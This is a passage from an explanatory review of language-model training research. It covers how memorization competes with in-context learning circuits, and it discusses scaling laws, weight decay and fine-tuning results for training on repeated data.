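N is the number of items in the context, and c₁ is the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label. The quantity c₂ lies between 0 and 1 and also depends on how much the MLP has memorized.

At the start, the MLP performs at chance, so c₁ is 0.5. By the time it gives the right label a probability of 95%, c₁ is 0.05, and the common factor c₁/N is ten times smaller. If the MLP memorizes every label first, almost no error is left for the head to correct, and the head never forms. The head does eventually form, however slowly, if the MLP lacks the capacity to memorize everything, because c₁ then stays above zero.

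The MLP and the head in this model share no parameters. They compete only because each reduces the error the other could learn from. At first the effect is one-sided, because the unfinished head is too weak to slow the MLP down. Once the head forms, it removes most of the error, and memorization slows sharply.

The model may also explain why in-context learning can fade with long training, as *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* found. Memorization continues slowly after the head forms. Once the MLP has memorized the labels, the head contributes little, and weight decay can shrink its weights toward zero. In Nguyen and Reddy's transformer, this happened only when weight decay was stronger on the attention head than on the MLP. In the Markov chain experiment, by contrast, a strategy with a lower training loss replaced the induction head.

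### Rivals that help each other

The Markov chain circuits share a first layer but need the second attention head to do different things. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* describes the opposite arrangement. Singh and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer, attention-only transformers on images of handwritten characters. Each sequence contained two labeled images and then a third to classify, which always showed the same character as one of the first two. Each of the 12,800 classes kept the same label throughout training.

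The networks first learned to copy the label of the matching image. Later they used both memory and context. They had memorized each character's label but could produce it only if it appeared somewhere in the sequence. When it was absent, they did barely better than chance. To see which strategy the networks were using, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the context. A network that relies on context gives the swapped label, while one that relies on memory gives the original. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the networks increasingly gave the original label instead of the swapped one.

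The second layer hardly changed during this transition. Its heads attended to a label and copied it under both strategies. The first-layer heads changed from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. When the researchers combined the final second layer with earlier versions of the first layer, the combined network behaved much as the original had at each of those stages. When they froze the first layer at some point in training, the behavior stopped changing too.

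Singh and colleagues conclude that the later strategy both competes with in-context learning and helps it emerge. In their setup, in-context learning could not emerge quickly on its own. As the later strategy slowly developed, it helped build the second layer that both needed. If it developed too fast, however, in-context learning never appeared. This may explain why Chan and colleagues saw in-context learning only with certain kinds of data.

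In-context learning also lasted when the context and the question used exactly the same image. Normally the two were different drawings of the same character, which presumably makes matching less reliable than recalling the label. With identical images, the memorizing strategy lost its long-term advantage.

Induction heads can also compete or cooperate with each other. In a three-layer transformer, an induction head can use layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. According to *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, the first two combinations help each other because both need layer 1 to attend to the previous token. The third competes with both because it uses the same layers differently. Which circuit forms depends on the random starting weights, but not only on which circuit starts out strongest, because a large starting weight in one circuit can help a second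 by holding back a third.

Gibson and colleagues did not test whether an early induction head helps pair recall develop. It might, since the first layer already attends to the previous state by the time the network starts to memorize. One could check this by preventing the second layer from matching and measuring whether pair recall takes longer to appear.

### What the circuits compete for

Two circuits can compete even when the network has enough parameters for both, because once one circuit predicts the training data, little error remains for the other to learn from. Reserving separate neurons for memorized data would prevent direct interference, but there would still be little error to learn from. Capacity matters more for whether memorization can eventually replace a general circuit. In the Markov chain experiment, memorization could do this only when the number of chains was below the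 memorizing circuit's limit.

The small transformer makes replacement more likely because its second layer has only one attention head, which can't fully match and fully pool at the same time. A language model has many heads and could keep both circuits. But having too few heads can't be the whole explanation, because in-context learning also faded in Singh and colleagues' networks, which had eight heads in each layer.

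The training data differs more. In the Markov chain task, every sequence comes from a chain that the network can memorize, so recall can improve every prediction. In Hernandez and colleagues' experiments, copying still helped predict the new text, so a replacement like the one seen with Markov chains seems unlikely except at the highest fractions of repeated data.

The models in the two settings also memorize different things. The transformer in the Markov chain task stores each chain's transition probabilities and never sees the same sequence twice, whereas a language model trained on repeated documents can store exact text. Learning speed may decide the outcome in both settings, but the threshold of 94 chains and the inverse-square delay apply only to the small network in which Gibson and colleagues measured them.

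## Repeating the whole training corpus

Developers may soon have to train language models on the same text several times, because fresh text is running short. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3%, while the compute used to train language models quadruples. The supply of some kinds of text is already fixed. The models in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) learned only from Polish written before 1918. A second pass over that corpus lowered their loss by 0.09 to 0.12 nats, about half as much as moving to a model two to three times larger. Around half of the gain from the second pass came from lowering the learning rate at the end of training, which might also have helped after one pass.

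Repeated passes also allowed the image classifiers to fit their training data and reach the interpolation peak. Language models could in principle reach the peak the same way.

### Why ordinary scaling curves have no peak

Plots of language models' test loss against their size usually show no peak, because the models are trained on far more text than they can store, and regularization and early stopping would flatten a peak anyway. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar argue from this that double descent has little direct relevance to practice. They say the same of grokking, which researchers mostly see on small algorithmic datasets. They warn against explanations that fit one curve but offer no wider insight. To parody such explanations, they counted how many of a network's weights round to prime numbers, and found that the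 count tracked test performance in both double descent and grokking.

Jeffares and van der Schaar still think these phenomena are worth studying, because they take few resources to reproduce and can expose mistakes in general theories. Double descent made researchers rethink the trade-off between bias and variance, and it led Heckel and Yilmaz to use separate step sizes for different layers. Jeffares and van der Schaar answer the objection that nobody can know in advance which explanations will prove useful by saying that researchers can guess better than chance.

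The claim about practice is weaker when text is scarce. Kim and colleagues trained on only 200 million tokens, which hold about 1.1 billion bits at the loss their models reached. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 300 million parameters could store all of that. The threshold is then no longer far out of reach, although the model would need far more passes over the data than the 8 or 16 that worked best.

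### A penalty for extra passes

In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes over the same text were nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text. They described the declining value of repetition with a formula for the effective number of tokens,

effective tokens = U · (1 + R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))),

where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant. If R* is 7.75, three extra passes are worth about 2.5 passes over new text, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 7.75.

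In this formula, another pass always lowers the loss slightly. Kim and colleagues found that the test loss eventually rose with more passes, and noted that Muennighoff's team had left out most runs where this happened when fitting the formula. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), the loss was lowest after roughly 9 to 14 passes over 10 to 100 million tokens, then rose.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore added an explicit penalty. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to a billion parameters, for up to 16 passes, and fitted

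loss = E + A/N^α + B/(U · (1 + R))^β + P · R^δ · (N/U^γ)^κ.

N is the number of parameters, and the other letters are constants. E is the lowest loss any model can reach. The next two terms are the loss added by a small model and by limited data, with repeated tokens counted as if they were new. The last term is the penalty for repetition. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, δ is about 1.7 and κ about 1.3, so doubling the number of extra passes roughly triples the penalty, and doubling the model size multiplies it by 2.5.

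The table applies their fitted formula to 200 million unique tokens. The second column shows the formula's third term, which is the same for both models.

| Passes | Cost of limited data | Penalty, 250M parameters | Loss, 250M parameters | Penalty, 500M parameters | Loss, 500M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 3.90 | 0 | 3.78 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.01 | 3.55 | 0.01 | 3.43 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 3.30 | 0.08 | 3.23 |
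| 8 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 3.21 | 0.34 | 3.29 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 3.41 | 1.23 | 4.03 |

Of the options shown, eight passes are best for the smaller model and four for the larger one.

Lovelace and colleagues tested the formula by training the models it recommended. For 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute, it recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, while Muennighoff's formula recommended 950 million parameters and seven passes. The larger model's loss was about 0.09 nats lower. The test was demanding because the 2.2-billion-parameter model was twice the size of any used in the fit.

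The exponents are less certain than the general form. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted the same formula to Muennighoff's published runs, δ was 1.04 and κ was 0.80, so the penalty grew about linearly with the number of extra passes and more slowly than linearly with model size.

### What a repeated token is worth

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the cost of repetition more directly. They trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters on 5 to 300 tokens per parameter, for up to 16 passes. They compared the repeated runs with two baselines, a single pass over the same text and a single pass over an equal number of fresh tokens. The extra loss compared with fresh text was about

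0.0203 · (R · N/U)^1.07

bits per byte, a unit that measures loss per byte of text instead of per token. The exponent is close to 1, so this cost is also nearly linear.

The formula explains why four passes seemed to do almost no harm. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, as the Chinchilla rule recommends, sees five unique tokens per parameter if it makes four passes. Repetition then raises the loss by about 0.01 bits per byte. With 16 passes and the same total number of tokens, it raises the loss by about 0.29 bits per byte.

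Chai and Xiong also worked out how much fresh text would have given the same improvement as the repeats. A token in the second pass was worth 87 to 102% of a fresh one. After eight passes, the average repeated token was worth nothing in models trained on 5 tokens per parameter, but still about 65% of a fresh token in those trained on 300. Its value fell to half after roughly

2.7 · (D/N)^0.24

passes, where D is the total number of training tokens, including repeats. That is about five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and ten at 300.

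Whether larger models should make fewer passes depends on how much unique text they have. When every model had the same billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion parameters. When the amount of unique text grew in proportion to model size, the best number of passes stayed near 4 on web text. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) likewise reports that larger datasets can usefully be repeated more times, based on a theory of linear regression and experiments on language models.

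Neither formula can represent a second descent, because the penalty only grows with more passes or larger models. Lovelace and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. It may not matter at the numbers of passes they tested, since the second descent that Hernandez and colleagues saw during training occurred with 100 or more repeats.

Repeating a whole corpus also differs from the experiments of Hernandez and colleagues and Chudnovsky and colleagues, who repeated only a small slice. In their experiments, more repeats meant a smaller slice to memorize, whereas the amount of text to memorize stays the same however many times the whole corpus repeats.

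### Stronger weight decay

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss can go with limited text but unlimited compute. They kept the data at 200 million tokens and trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, tuning the learning rate and number of passes for each size. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a tenfold increase in size still improved the loss by less than 0.1 nats, and the largest model did worse than the one with 600 million parameters.

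When they tuned the weight decay as well, the loss fell steadily with size. The best settings used far more weight decay than usual.

| Parameters | Passes | Weight decay | Learning rate | Weight decay × learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 16 | 0.8 | 0.003 | 0.0024 |
| 300 million | 16 | 1.6 | 0.003 | 0.0048 |
| 600 million | 8 | 3.2 | 0.001 | 0.0032 |
| 1.4 billion | 8 | 3.2 | 0.001 | 0.0032 |

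With N in billions of parameters, the fitted curve is

loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

so doubling the model roughly halves its distance from the floor of 3.43. Four models are few for a curve with three constants, although repeating the fit with different random seeds moved the floor by at most 0.02. The benefit doesn't depend on extrapolation. By the team's estimate, the standard recipe would need 2.1 times as much data to match their tuned 1.4-billion-parameter model.

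As Kim and colleagues point out, the steady improvement matches the linear theory, in which larger models are never worse when the ridge penalty is optimal. The size of the penalty matches the theory less closely. In the simplest regression, the best penalty is proportional to the number of features. The best weight decay also rose with model size, but in the usual version of the optimizer they used, each step shrinks the weights by the weight decay multiplied by the learning rate. That product, shown in the last column of the table, does not rise steadily.

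The experiment also does not show that the rise in loss under ordinary weight decay was the start of an interpolation peak. The team trained no model above 1.4 billion parameters in this comparison, so they did not observe a second descent. Even so, the result suggests that research on double descent is relevant to practice. Developers had kept a weight decay of 0.1 from models trained on plenty of fresh text, and it failed when text was scarce. Research on double descent had already shown why stronger regularization should help.

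Strong weight decay hurts performance when there is little repetition. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut their penalty coefficient by about 70% but increased the loss after a single pass. With 250 million unique tokens and a moderate amount of compute, the two settings performed about equally. With roughly three times as much compute, strong weight decay gave a loss about 0.13 nats lower.

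Averaging several models helped even more. Three 300-million-parameter models together reached a loss below 3.43, the lowest predicted for a single model of any size. The best large ensembles used members trained for more passes with less weight decay, so each member was more overfitted than the best single model. If much of the overfitting differs between members, averaging would cancel it, as it did near the peak in image classifiers. Kim and colleagues suggest instead that separately trained models learn different useful features, though both explanations could be true.

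The lowest loss of 3.43 also depends on the training method. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that batch size, which earlier work had mostly neglected, changes the lowest loss that repetition can reach. According to the paper, the best settings can require too many training steps to be practical.

### When memorizing improves reasoning

Repetition can be far more useful in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialized dataset. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models on long worked solutions written by other models. They kept the number of updates at 51,200, with one example per update, and varied how many different examples the model saw. The table gives average accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level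 science questions.

| Passes | Different examples | Olmo3-7B accuracy | Olmo3-7B training tokens predicted correctly | Qwen3-4B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 75.7% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 92.2% | 29.1% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 100% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 100% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B did best after memorizing its training examples almost completely. It also lost less of its general knowledge than models trained for one pass over more examples.

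Memorizing did hurt by the measure used to define double descent, because loss on new worked solutions rose with the number of passes. But a model can give low probability to the exact words of someone else's solution and still solve the problem correctly in its own way.

Much of the improvement came from models finishing more of their answers within the length limit. After one pass, they finished only 24%, which capped their accuracy at about that level. After 32 passes, they finished about 89%. Several passes seem to teach a model to finish long solutions.

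The examples may have taught the models little new reasoning. In a separate test, Olmo3-7B did about as well after training on solutions with wrong final answers as after training on solutions with right ones. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning brought out abilities the model already had, though they say they haven't established the cause. They also note that the wrong solutions may have come from harder problems, which could have made those solutions more useful for training.

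Capacity was hardly an issue. The 400 examples contain at most 4 million tokens, or 20 million bits at a high estimate of 5 bits per token. At 1 bit per parameter, storing them would use less than 0.3% of a 7-billion-parameter model's capacity. These models had also already formed their general circuits, whereas a model learning language from scratch has to find them while it memorizes.

The accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, peaked at eight passes through the training corpus and had fallen by more than half by 128 passes. The model had memorized nearly all its training tokens by 16 passes, so the later decline may come from continued training on memorized examples.

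### What counts as a repeat

The formulas count every repeat of a token equally, but the effect of a repeat depends on when it occurs. When Chai and Xiong showed a model each part of the corpus several times in a row before moving on, its loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than with ordinary passes over the whole corpus. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) suggest that a repeat is most useful after the model has begun to forget the text. After 1 to 5 billion further tokens, a 100-million-parameter model had lost most of its advantage on text it had already seen.

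Zuo and colleagues report that repeated text lowered the loss as quickly as new text when each pass was 4 billion tokens long. But longer passes also contained more unique text, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the spacing between repeats. In another experiment, they repeated 800 million tokens of mathematics and added 50 million tokens of web text to each pass. Accuracy on mathematics problems improved greatly although the spacing hardly changed, which suggests that variety matters too.

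Some kinds of text can also be repeated more times than others before the loss starts to rise. In Chai and Xiong's small models, the loss on computer code was well above its lowest point after 16 passes, while the loss on books had not yet risen. Splitting the text into different tokens on each pass reduced the harm from heavy repetition, but made the results worse at four passes or fewer.

A text may count as a repeat even when none of its sentences recur. Joshua Kazdan and colleagues examined this in a 2026 paper on scale-dependent data duplication, which, according to Chai and Xiong, relates overlap in meaning to repeated training. For example, two news agencies might report the same football match in different words. A small model could learn different phrases from each report, while a large model that already knows the phrases might learn only the score, which is the same in both.

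If so, the amount of effectively unique text would shrink as models grow, and formulas that count unique tokens would underestimate how much repetition harms large models. Chai and Xiong found no sign that their formula needed a correction for size, but their main experiments used models of at most 361 million parameters. Their baseline of fresh text would also contain overlapping reports of this kind, so the comparison might not reveal the effect.
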